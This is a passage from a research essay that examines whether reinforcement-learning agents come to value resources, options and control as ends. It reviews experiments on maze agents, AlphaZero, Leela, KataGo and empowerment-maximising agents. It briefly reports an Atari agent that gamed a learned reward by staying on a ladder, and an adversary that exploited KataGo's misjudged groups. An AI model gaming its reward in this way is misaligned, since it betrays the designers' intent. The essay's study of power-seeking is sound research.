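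Designers may also separate the tasks themselves. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning of Drone Aerobatics by Exploiting Geometric Symmetries* (2026) trains one agent on four manoeuvres, each with its own kind of reward. Its critic has shared layers but a separate output for each manoeuvre, on the grounds that a single output would tend to conflate the rewards. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) compares a fully shared critic with two alternatives, one with several outputs and one that uses extra input to adjust its features. Late in training, both alternatives had a lower average value error than the shared critic in 11 of 16 video games.

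Tasks also differ in how much reward they offer. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found that critics that predict the whole distribution of returns, not just the average, worked poorly across many robot tasks. The suggested reason is that the distributions vary so much between tasks. A shared weight on resources would have the same problem. If a key is worth 1 in one game and 50 in another, no single weight is right for both, so the network has to take the game into account.

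A network with a separate output for each task can still learn a shared feature, because the outputs usually draw on the same layers. *VaDar* (2026) describes a critic with one output for each subgoal, in which the features learned for one subgoal are available to all the others. The shared layers might therefore represent resources while each output sets how much value they add. For a new task, such a critic needs a new output, which starts without any learned preference for resources. By contrast, a single network that takes the task as an instruction gives an estimate for any instruction, including one that wasn't in its training. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) trains one large value network on many tasks, compares it with a version that has separate outputs, and uses the large network's learned parameters as the starting point for single tasks.

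But better scores or faster learning on a new task wouldn't show what the shared layers track. They might track progress, meaning how much of the task the agent has done, instead of resources. Progress predicts reward in almost any task with an end, and in a maze game it rises as the agent collects keys. An experimenter could separate the two by giving the agent extra keys at the start of a level, which increases its resources but not its progress. The difference matters for premise 5, because an agent that values progress has no reason to keep collecting keys after it finishes.

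### Mazes with coloured shapes

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on how value passes between shared and specific features. The agents moved through small random mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They received a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step.

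Brown and Young trained one agent on each of twelve possible goals, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, which could be any of the eight red or black objects. This gave 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

To test the agents, Brown and Young put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either, over 100 runs. They used 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that no training goal had had, which makes 276 pairs. Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two objects, so the choices might have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as the Elo system does for chess players. The chance that the agent picks object A over object B is then

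$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}},$$

so a lead of 200 points means A wins about 76% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the rest. This figure leaves out near-ties and covers a larger set of about 300 agents, including some that had trained with distracting objects in the maze. A single score per object therefore describes most of the agents' choices.

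The scores also show that the agents had usually come to value shape more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross went for crosses more than for red things, but one trained on a red diamond went mainly for red things. So the feature an agent generalised from depended on what its network picked up easily as well as on what had earned reward.

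Values from the first stage persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds, although neither had earned it any reward for 3 million steps. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent trained on one red object and then on a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross.

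Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model. Each feature has a value, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training on a goal raises that object's value to a fixed target. If all features are equally easy to learn, start at zero and don't affect one another, the goal's features share the increase equally. With a target of 1, the model gives these values:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
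|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

After training on the red diamond, red is worth 0.5, so the red cross starts the second stage halfway to its target. Red also gains part of the remaining half. If training continued with red objects of new shapes, red's value would rise to 0.88, then 0.94, and each new shape would gain half as much as the one before. A long series of tasks could therefore concentrate value on the one feature they share.

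The full model also allows for features that are easier to learn or that the network confuses with one another. It predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. A version given only the last goal was right in 77.3%, so earlier training clearly mattered. A version given both goals but not their order was right in 87.1%, so the order had only a small effect on average.

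These results support part of premise 3. A feature shared by several goals can gain value at the expense of more specific features, and this can affect how agents treat objects that weren't in training. But the features were colours and shapes, which only marked the goal, whereas a resource such as a key helps an agent reach it. Redness is also about as easy to detect as a shared feature can be, since it has its own channel in the image the agent receives. The experiment doesn't show that an agent trained on keys in one game and coins in another would find what keys and coins have in common.

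Brown and Young acknowledge other limits to their study. They used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one random starting point per agent, and no agent had more than two stages of training. The agents also could not learn in advance that a blue diamond was now worthless, so their persistent preference for it may have been a false expectation of reward rather than a context-free want.

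### When a search chooses the reward

In all these cases the reward stays fixed, and the question is how far value spreads from it. A means can also become an end if the reward changes to include it. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto studied this possibility in 2009 and 2010 by separating the designer's measure of success from the reward the agent learns from, and searching for the reward that made agents most successful across many environments. The rewards they selected favoured helpful intermediate events as well as success.

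Their search tried out candidate rewards exhaustively, which restricted it to simple ones, such as a preference for certain objects. Later researchers replaced it with gradient methods. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used a neural network as the reward and trained it over many agents' lifetimes, each made up of many episodes. The aim was to find the parameters $\eta$ of the reward network that maximise

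$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}\big[G^{\text{life}}\big],$$

where $G^{\text{life}}$ is the total task reward an agent earns over its lifetime. Each agent starts with random behaviour and learns only from the reward network's output. Zheng and colleagues then work out how a small change to the reward network would have changed what the agent learned, and so how much it would have earned, and adjust the network accordingly. This is called a meta-gradient, because it passes through the agent's own learning.

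One of the environments, Key-Box, has a key and three boxes. The agent must pick up the key before it can open a box, and only the boxes affect the task reward. Agents trained on the task reward alone never learned to open a box. New agents trained on the learned reward, which reflected that every box requires the key, came close to the best possible strategy.

This route differs from the one in the five premises. Suppose a search like this settles on a reward of 0.2 for picking up a key, and the agent then keeps learning in mazes without boxes. An ordinary agent gets no reward for keys there, so its estimate of their value falls towards 0. An agent with the selected reward gets 0.2 every time, so its estimate settles at 0.2 or above, and it should give up nearly that much other reward to fetch a useless key. The agent now values the key as an end, although the key is still a means to what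 the search selects for. More training won't remove this preference unless the search changes the reward again.

The preference can also pass from one kind of agent to another. Zheng and colleagues developed a reward with actor-critic agents in a similar environment that had no key. The reward still worked when they used it to train agents by Q-learning, and they also used it to train agents that had extra ways of moving. A learned reward describes what to aim for, so it doesn't depend on how a particular agent chooses its actions.

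However, a search doesn't have to produce a fixed preference. The reward network of Zheng and colleagues received the agent's whole history as input, so it could stop rewarding something that was no longer helpful. In an environment with a hidden goal, it rewarded agents for visiting new places until they found the goal, and then for returning to it. When the rewards for two objects swapped at regular intervals, it began to discourage the agent's current choice shortly before each swap. Similarly, a reward function that can detect when keys are useless can stop rewarding them. The risk of rewarding useless keys is greater if the reward function is simple, or if it was selected in environments where keys were never useless.

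Researchers have since seen agents treat means as ends when the reward comes from people's judgements rather than from a search. Marklund and colleagues discuss Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 with learned reward functions. These functions tended to reward the agent when real reward was close. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to cross a ladder to reach a key and finish the level. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because it could collect the learned reward indefinitely, while finishing the level would have ended the game. A search over lifetimes would have rejected this learned reward, since an agent that never leaves the ladder gets no more real reward from the game.

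## What do chess and Go networks value?

The reward in chess rules out the mistake that kept the Atari agent on its ladder. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no reward for capturing even a queen. As *Chess AI* explains, AlphaZero's training target for the value of a position was the final result alone: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

In chess, a side's material is the pieces it holds, and its mobility is how freely those pieces can move. Material is a resource, and mobility is roughly a count of options. If a network trained only on game results attaches value to either, that value must have spread from winning. Chess also has positions where a large material advantage is useless, and a person can work out why.

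### Hand-written and early learned evaluations

People wrote the first evaluations by hand. *On the Value of Chess Squares* reports that Alan Turing and David Champernowne gave credit for the mobility and safety of the pieces and the king, and for the ability to castle. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in 1959, learned weights for features of the board by a forerunner of temporal-difference learning. Samuel didn't reward the program for winning but deliberately substituted a means to it, having more pieces than the opponent. He fixed the weight on that advantage, and the program adjusted its other weights until its evaluations agreed with those a few moves later.

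In 1997 Don Beal and Martin Smith used temporal differences and self-play to learn what each chess piece is worth, with no values built in. Other learning programs of the time relied on people to choose the features, such as the number of weak pawns in NeuroChess. AlphaZero receives the positions of the pieces and a few facts such as castling rights, so its network has to compute any summary of material or mobility itself.

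### Material and mobility in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for such summaries with linear probes. They saved copies of the network across a million training steps and recorded its activations on positions from human games. For each concept, they trained a separate probe at each of the network's 20 layers on up to 100,000 positions, then tested it on new ones. A probe scores 1 if it predicts the concept perfectly and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average.

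Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with a hand-written evaluation. Its material score adds up piece values that depend on the phase of the game. Its mobility score depends on how many squares the pieces attack.

Each layer has 16,384 activations, so McGrath and colleagues penalised probes for using many of them. In the longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a probe could read either side's piece count at every layer and every stage of training, even from the raw board. It could read the difference between the two counts only after training, and more so in deeper layers. Computing the difference takes one subtraction, but on the raw board it depends on hundreds of inputs, too many for a penalised probe. Training concentrated it in a few activations, making it the kind of internal quantity that premise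 2 requires.

Stockfish's more elaborate material score, by contrast, became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 steps. The network may use something like this score as an intermediate result and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Mobility, along with many other concepts, became much easier to read at around 32,000 steps.

McGrath and colleagues then asked how these concepts relate to the network's value output. They fitted the formula

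$$\hat v = \tanh(w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + b)$$

to the value output at each stage, where each $c$ is a concept and each $w$ its weight. With piece counts as the only concepts, the relative weights came close to the usual piece values after 128,000 steps. With six broader Stockfish concepts, no weight differed reliably from zero before training. Material and space were the first to do so, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed only after 8,000 steps, and their weights stayed small until about 32,000.

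These weights show the order in which concepts came to matter. They don't show how much of the value output material alone accounts for, though McGrath and colleagues call material "strongly indicative" of the network's evaluation. The weights are also correlations, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a concept can be readable from a network without the network relying on it.

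The games fit the same order. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared successive versions of the program before seeing the other results. The version at 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, and it lost all 100 games against the version at 32,000 steps, which evaluated it soundly. The version at 64,000 steps sometimes gave up material for a long-term attack, and the 32,000-step version tended to underestimate such attacks. By 128,000 steps, the program better predicted which attacks would fail, so it could sometimes accept the sacrificed material, defend and win.

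So AlphaZero first learned that material is good, and later got better at recognizing when something else matters more. In the linear example, the shared weights also developed before the local ones. But the AlphaZero measurements used positions from ordinary games, where an extra piece is usually useful. They would therefore give similar weights for a network that valued material everywhere and one that valued it only where it could be used.

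AlphaZero's network may do more than count the pieces on the board. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In all 12 where the probe scored White too highly, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish leaves such captures to its search, while AlphaZero's network seems to anticipate some of them.

Newer work relies less on a list of human concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* searches AlphaZero for concepts that people don't already have. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) breaks a network's activations into features, interprets each one by the squares that activate it most, and checks the interpretation with rule-based tests. Some components are narrow. For example, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers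 in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes earlier work on a small network where one attention head helps suppress aimless knight moves. A network can therefore contain both a broad summary of mobility and specific rules about which mobility is worth having.

All this evidence concerns one game at a time. DeepMind trained separate AlphaZero networks for chess and Go, so neither network had to learn what a bishop and a Go stone have in common. The results support premise 2 across many positions within a game, but they don't show that it holds across tasks that look different.

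### Piece values under other rules

If a piece is valuable because of what it can do, its value should change when the rules do. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine variants. For each set of rules, they generated 10,000 games at one second per move and fitted a formula like the one above, with piece counts as inputs and the result of the game as the target. These are some of their estimates, with a pawn counted as 1:

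| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns may always advance two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Letting pawns move sideways makes them more useful, and their estimated value rises from a third of a knight in ordinary chess to more than half of one. Because the table measures value in pawns, this rise explains most of the queen's apparent loss of more than a third of its value in the last row. A queen is worth between 3.0 and 3.3 knights in every row.

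This supports premise 1, because it measures how material correlates with winning when AlphaZero plays both sides. It is weaker evidence about what the network values, since Tomašev and colleagues fitted game results rather than the network's value output. Each set of rules also had its own network, so even a crude estimate that gives every pawn the same value in every position would track the average usefulness of pawns under the rules its network was trained on.

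Changing the rules for a single trained network would be a more telling test. Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces, comes fairly close to this. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) cites a network that plays ordinary chess without search at a world-class rating of 2750 but drops to near amateur level in Chess960. The pieces move as before, so their worth should be much the same. Much of the network's skill must therefore depend on familiar arrangements, though the drop doesn't show whether its piece values also failed.

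### Positions where extra pieces are useless

In a fortress, the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side can't break, however many extra pieces it has. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) collected 53 positions of this kind and close variations on them. Some come from the mathematician Roger Penrose, who proposed a puzzle that is easy for people and hard for chess programs. Zahavy and colleagues had a program search each position and evaluate it as a win, a draw or a loss, then scored that evaluation.

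In Penrose's original position, White has a king and four pawns. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. By the usual count of 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop and 1 for a pawn, Black leads by 33 to 4. But Black's queen and rooks are trapped between their own king and pawns. Only the bishops can move, and all three are on dark squares, so they can never attack a light one. The game is a draw because White's king can keep moving between light squares indefinitely.

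It is White's turn, with seven legal moves. Four move the king to a light square and keep the draw. The other three are pawn moves, two of which capture a rook, but all three lose because they let Black's trapped pieces out.

Zahavy and colleagues tested an AlphaZero they had trained with a reduced setup. By their reading of its output, the network alone evaluated the position as a win for White, and search changed this to a loss for White. Both evaluations are wrong. In a second position, Black is ahead by a knight and three bishops, and the pawns are equal. The network alone again predicted a White win, but search corrected this to a draw.

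A program that simply overvalued material would have favoured Black. The network's own error favoured White, so a fixed bias towards material can't explain it. The position is so unlike ordinary chess that the network's estimate may have had little to do with the piece count. The evaluation after search does favour the side with more pieces, but search still relies on the same network, averaging its estimates of the positions that possible continuations lead to. In a fortress, nothing decisive happens until the game is drawn by repetition or by the rule that ends it after 50 moves each without a capture or pawn move. Most of the continuations therefore stop at positions that the network also misjudges.

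Tests with Stockfish give clearer evidence that extra material can distort an evaluation. Zahavy and colleagues varied Penrose's position and checked the results with a web version of Stockfish, which wasn't running at full strength. Stockfish correctly evaluated the position as a draw with one free bishop instead of three, but not with two. It was correct again when three pawns replaced the second bishop, which keeps the total material the same on the usual count, but wrong when a fourth pawn was added. They suggest that engines misjudge positions once the surplus of material passes some threshold.

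The amount of material can't be the whole explanation, since a bishop and three pawns had different effects despite having the same nominal value. In the second position, adding a rook on the only square open to Black's king increased Black's lead by 5, but it also left Black with fewer moves to consider and seemed to make the evaluation easier. Adding a piece usually changes both how much material a side has and how much there is to calculate, and only the amount of material is relevant to premise 3.

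### Learning that the pieces are useless

The reduced AlphaZero evaluated 3.64% of the 53 positions correctly, even with a million simulated continuations for each. The full training setup raised this to 40.88%. Stockfish 15 scored 42.3%, and Crystal, a version of Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses, scored 54.48%.

Zahavy and colleagues also trained a team of ten AlphaZero players that shared one network. Nine of them received a bonus for placing their pieces differently from the others. This variety in style did little to teach the players to recognize fortresses. The team solved only 43.4% of the positions, even counting a position as solved if any of the ten solved it.

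Practice did much more. Zahavy and colleagues let the reduced AlphaZero start half of its training games from puzzle positions, without giving it the answers. They also tried holding some positions back:

| Fortress positions used in training | Positions tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 53 | 3.64% |
| All 53 | The same 53 | 96.23% |
| A random 36 | The other 17 | 88.24% |
| All except Penrose's original and its variations | Those 17 | 11.76% |

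The same learning method could therefore correct the mistake from game results alone. The retrained network got the value of Penrose's original position right even without search. In a version with some further changes, including positions already partway towards a draw under the 50-move rule, it evaluated all 53 correctly.

The last two rows are the most relevant to premise 3. Each has 17 test positions, so the scores represent 15 and 2 correct answers respectively. A network that had practised on some variations of a fortress could handle others, but almost nothing it learned carried over to fortresses built on a different plan. It should have done better on these if it had learned the general rule that pieces are worthless when they can't break through. It had probably learned corrections tied to particular patterns, like the local weights in the linear example.

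Ordinary training does little to teach the network the general rule. AlphaZero's value output is trained on squared error. Suppose that one position in 10,000 is a fortress, and that the network predicts 0.8 for the side with more pieces when the correct value is 0. The mistake adds $0.8^2/10{,}000 = 0.000064$ to the average error. Almost any small improvement in evaluating ordinary positions would reduce the average error more than correcting this mistake. An estimate can therefore be very accurate on average and still have a large error in situations where a resource is useless, as long as the agent seldom encounters them.

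### Territory, liberties and dead groups in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of them. Stones are a resource, and liberties are a little like open options, because a group with many liberties is harder to capture quickly.

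A Go network that values territory is valuing part of what decides the game, unlike a chess network that values a rook, which is a means to winning. Under a common scoring rule in Go, a player scores one for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point those stones surround, and the higher total wins. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, is explicitly trained to predict who will own each point at the end of the game. Its network also receives some counts of liberties as inputs, so premise 2 is true by construction for liberties.

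A group is dead if its owner can't save it from capture. Its stones are still on the board and it may have many liberties left, but it is worth nothing to its owner. If a dead group has 20 stones and surrounds 6 empty points, mistaking it for a living one credits its owner with 26 points that belong to the opponent, so the estimated margin is wrong by 52.

Strong programs do make this mistake. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, and it won games by capturing large groups that KataGo had evaluated as safe, even though it was a poor Go player in general. KataGo's evaluations of which groups were safe had been reliable in its own games but failed in a kind of position that those games rarely produced. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested several defences, including further training against such attacks. Some stopped the known attacks, but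 newly trained opponents still beat them. As with AlphaZero's fortresses, training corrected familiar cases better than the general error.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) has language models look for properties that appear after one move but not after an alternative, and scores each explanation by how well it carries over to new positions. Language models that were simply asked to explain chess moves often relied on surface details and scored poorly. The new method nearly tripled the average score and found useful concepts in Go without adjustment. It explains moves and doesn't read a game network's activations, but its test is the right one for a feature claimed to be general, because the feature must hold in positions it didn't come from.

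### From a high evaluation to a want

AlphaZero chooses moves according to how likely they seem to lead to a win. If it takes a useless rook because its evaluation overestimates how much the rook will help it win, it has made a mistake about chess, but it doesn't yet value material for its own sake.

If AlphaZero collected pieces in a game it was already winning, that wouldn't settle whether it values them for their own sake. Its reward has no discount for delay, so a win in 60 moves is worth the same as a win in 20, and taking a few useless pawns on the way doesn't reduce its reward.

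Penrose's position comes closer to a real test, because White can take a rook only by giving up the draw. A network with a strong general pull towards captures should favour the two moves that take a rook. The reduced AlphaZero gave all the legal moves about the same probability before search. This is weak evidence against such a pull, since a network that could not evaluate the position might also spread probability evenly. The retrained network, which had learned the position's value, rated the king moves as draws and the others as losses.

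The most detailed evidence of a preference overriding a better judgement comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its network has one output that chooses moves and another that estimates value. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move each layer would choose if the later layers added nothing. They found thousands of puzzles where a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output replaced it. In a set of 8,648 such puzzles, 87.3% of the solutions gave up material, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases. Yet in 97.0% of them, its value output rated the position after the winning move above the one after the move it chose.

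So the part that evaluates was usually right, and the part that chooses went against it, contrary to premise 4.

The preference seems to be for safety rather than material. Sandmann and colleagues measured how strongly each layer favours moves that improve features such as king safety, and found that the late layers shift from attack towards defence. Caution is sensible in most games, but these puzzles are exceptions. When the researchers altered the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of them. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change fixed 519 but spoiled 129.

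The habit also disappears with enough calculation. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the right answer. By contrast, a network that valued material regardless of context would have to accept a worse result to take a piece even when its own value output already treated that piece as useless.

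## What happens when an agent is rewarded directly for options and control?

AlphaZero learns to value mobility only because mobility helps it win. Some researchers have instead built agents that seek options or control directly, often with no other task. These agents are designed to value options or control regardless of context, so we can see how this affects their behavior and what its drawbacks are.

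### Empowerment

Money gives a person more to choose from, high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and Othello players do better when they have more legal moves. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a single measure for all of these. An agent's empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between its next $n$ actions, $A$, and what it senses afterwards, $S'$:

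$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S') = \max_{p(a)} \big[H(S') - H(S' \mid A)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and equals $\log_2 N$ for $N$ equally likely outcomes. The first term is large if the agent's actions could lead to many situations. The second is the uncertainty that remains once we know the agent's actions. The maximum covers every way of choosing actions, including ways the agent would never use, so empowerment measures what the agent could do.

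In a deterministic world the second term is zero, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of situations the agent can reach. On a grid where the agent can stay put or move in four directions, its one-step empowerment depends on the walls around it:

| Position | Cells it can reach | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 |
| Dead end | 2 | 1.00 |

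Chance reduces empowerment. If an agent can choose among three corridors that each reliably lead to a different room, its empowerment is 1.58 bits. If each corridor leads to its own room 80% of the time and to each of the other two 10% of the time, 0.92 bits of uncertainty remain after the agent has chosen, so its empowerment is 0.66 bits. A trapdoor that drops the agent into one of the three rooms at random gives it 0 bits.

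The formula has no term for what a situation is worth. Suppose an agent is shut in a closet two cells long, with a door beside it that opens onto a row of ten empty rooms, each one cell long.

| Steps allowed | Door shut | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 2.81 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.58 |

With ten steps to plan for, opening the door raises the agent's empowerment by 2.58 bits, although there is nothing in the rooms.

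Empowerment also depends on the agent's senses. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe it as a measure of both control and the ability to sense that control. On an open grid, an agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push but that had no use. Empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 combinations of final positions for the agent and the box. If the agent couldn't see the box, its empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits.

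*Empowerment*, a second 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, describes a hypothetical animal that lives in the dark but can make a flash its own eyes detect. If evolution selected for empowerment, it would keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful in the ordinary sense.

Wanting options is different from wanting resources. Suppose every chest in a maze is already open, so a key is useless, and the agent can pick up the key but can't put it down. While the key is on the floor, the agent can still end up with or without it. Taking the key removes that choice and lowers the agent's empowerment. An agent that maximises empowerment might therefore leave the key where it is, and a test for hoarding would not detect that it wants options.

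### Agents with no task reward

Calculating empowerment exactly means going through every sequence of actions. With five actions and ten steps there are almost ten million. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with a lower bound that neural networks can improve by training:

$$E \ge H(A) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(A \mid s, S')\big]$$

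The network $q$, called the decoder, predicts which actions the agent took from where it started and where it ended up. Suppose the agent has three buttons. One opens the left door, and the other two open the right door. If the agent presses each equally often, $H(A)$ is 1.58 bits. The right door opens two thirds of the time, and even a perfect decoder then can't tell which of two buttons was pressed, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. This lowers the bound to 0.92 bits. If the agent instead presses the left door's button half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, the bound rises to 1 bit, the correct value for two possible outcomes.

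Mohamed and Rezende's agents saw only pixels, planned five steps ahead and received no external reward. In two rooms separated by a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent collected it, and then near the door. In a maze that was filling with lava, an agent built a wall to protect itself. In a physics simulation, an agent learned to escape a predator that would have sent it to a random place.

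These results resemble what the five premises predict, but they have a different cause. The agent chose each action by estimating how much empowerment it would have afterwards. The key attracted the agent because it estimated that having the key would let it reach more places, not because value had spread to the key from past rewards.

A plan made of fixed actions can badly underestimate control, because it can't respond to surprises. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, therefore trained agents to have a repertoire of behaviours that react to what happens on the way. The agent picks a behaviour $\Omega$, follows it from $s_0$ to a final situation $s_f$, and receives the reward

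$$\log q(\Omega \mid s_0, s_f) - \log p(\Omega \mid s_0),$$

where $p$ is the probability of picking that behaviour and $q$ is the decoder's estimate of the same probability once it has seen where the agent ended up. With 30 equally likely behaviours, the agent earns 4.91 bits if the decoder is certain of the right one and nothing if the decoder has learned nothing. The agent therefore learns behaviours that reliably end in different places.

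One environment had a narrow corridor next to an open square. In the square, a wrong move sent the agent to a trap. The safe moves depended on which cell the agent was in, and moves sometimes failed, so any fixed sequence of moves soon went wrong. Control measured over fixed sequences was therefore highest in the corridor, and an agent maximising that measure would have stayed there. Agents that could react to their current position learned to move safely around the square. In a noisy grid of four rooms, the reacting agents could reliably reach about 46 end points, compared with about 5 for agents that committed to a fixed sequence.

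Without noise, agents in four rooms learned to reach about 403 end points, often passing straight through the narrow doors. In a small grid with three blocks, an agent first learned to move around and later to push the blocks, until it could produce about 1,200 different arrangements. It ignored objects that moved at random, because it couldn't control them.

When Gregor and colleagues later placed a reward in a four-room grid, agents that had practised control learned to collect it much faster than agents that started from scratch. This gives premise 1 some support, although only from one simple task. Gregor and colleagues also point out that an action is of no use to an agent that can't learn how to do it. They suggest aiming for situations where the agent expects to have the most control after learning, which could mean accepting less control at first.

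More recent work also uses empowerment to help agents explore. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) notes, however, that if the agent's model of its environment is wrong, the agent may seek situations where its actions increase uncertainty.

### Keeping many futures possible

Other researchers reward an agent for the variety of its possible futures. In 2013 Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed causal entropic forces, which push a system towards states with the greatest variety of possible future paths. Mohamed and Rezende found that their empowerment maps of simple rooms matched this approach's results.

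The maximum occupancy principle, from Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, rewards an agent for actually varying what it does. In its simplest version, the value of a situation is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(A \mid s_0) + \gamma H(A \mid s_1) + \gamma^2 H(A \mid s_2) + \dots\big],$$

where each term is the entropy of the agent's choice at that step. An agent that can always choose freely among five actions earns 2.32 bits a step, which adds up to 23.2 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. If it runs out of energy after ten steps and can never act again, the total is only 15.1. Food is therefore valuable to this agent, although nobody rewarded it for eating.

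Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in an arena of four rooms, each with a small food source. The occupancy agent built up its energy and then explored all four rooms. When its energy ran low, it went almost straight to food. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time near one source, and an agent that moved at random died before exploring much of the arena.

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes this as a reversal of the usual picture, in which curiosity serves reward. The occupancy agent seeks variety for its own sake and food only as a means to it. Its energy store has a maximum, so more food does nothing once the store is full. An agent can therefore want options regardless of context and still treat resources purely as a means.

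Empowerment and occupancy lead to different behaviour. An agent that maximises empowerment goes where it has the most options, such as the middle of a large empty room, and has no reason to leave, because it gains nothing by using them. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that such agents tend to settle into behaviour with little variety. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compared the two in a small grid with food sources in opposite corners, where the agent could tell whether a source had food only by going there. The occupancy agent kept moving between the two sources, while the empowerment agent mostly stayed near one.

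In its full version, occupancy can also reward the agent for unpredictable results of its actions. This is a weakness, because agents could then be drawn to a room that moved them at random whatever they did. The room could also repel them, depending on how much weight they gave to the future, since an agent stuck there can't count on getting food.

### Where empowerment misleads

The number of steps over which empowerment is measured is an arbitrary choice, and it can change the result completely. Suppose an agent in a hall must enter one of four rooms, and every room sends it back to the hall on the next step. After one step it could be in any of the four rooms, so its empowerment is 2 bits. After two steps it is always in the hall, so its empowerment is 0. The value keeps alternating between 2 and 0 as the number of steps increases. Turner and colleagues give an example of this kind and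 argue that POWER, which uses the agent's own discount for delay, handles it better.

Empowerment also keeps growing when extra options add almost no reward. If each room contains a random reward between 0 and 1, the best of 500 rooms gives a reward of 0.998 on average, and the best of 1,000 gives 0.999. Doubling the number of rooms still adds one bit of empowerment. An agent rewarded for empowerment would find Thorstad's Dreamland, with its endless ways of counting sheep, very attractive if it could tell those ways apart.

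In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found similar problems in more realistic settings. They measured "effective empowerment", the information that an agent's action carries about its situation a random number of steps later, if the agent keeps acting as it normally does. This measure ignores options that the agent never uses, so it is closer to on-policy value than to optimal value. To estimate it from text, they trained networks to score how well a later observation matches the current one, with and without the action as an input. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores.

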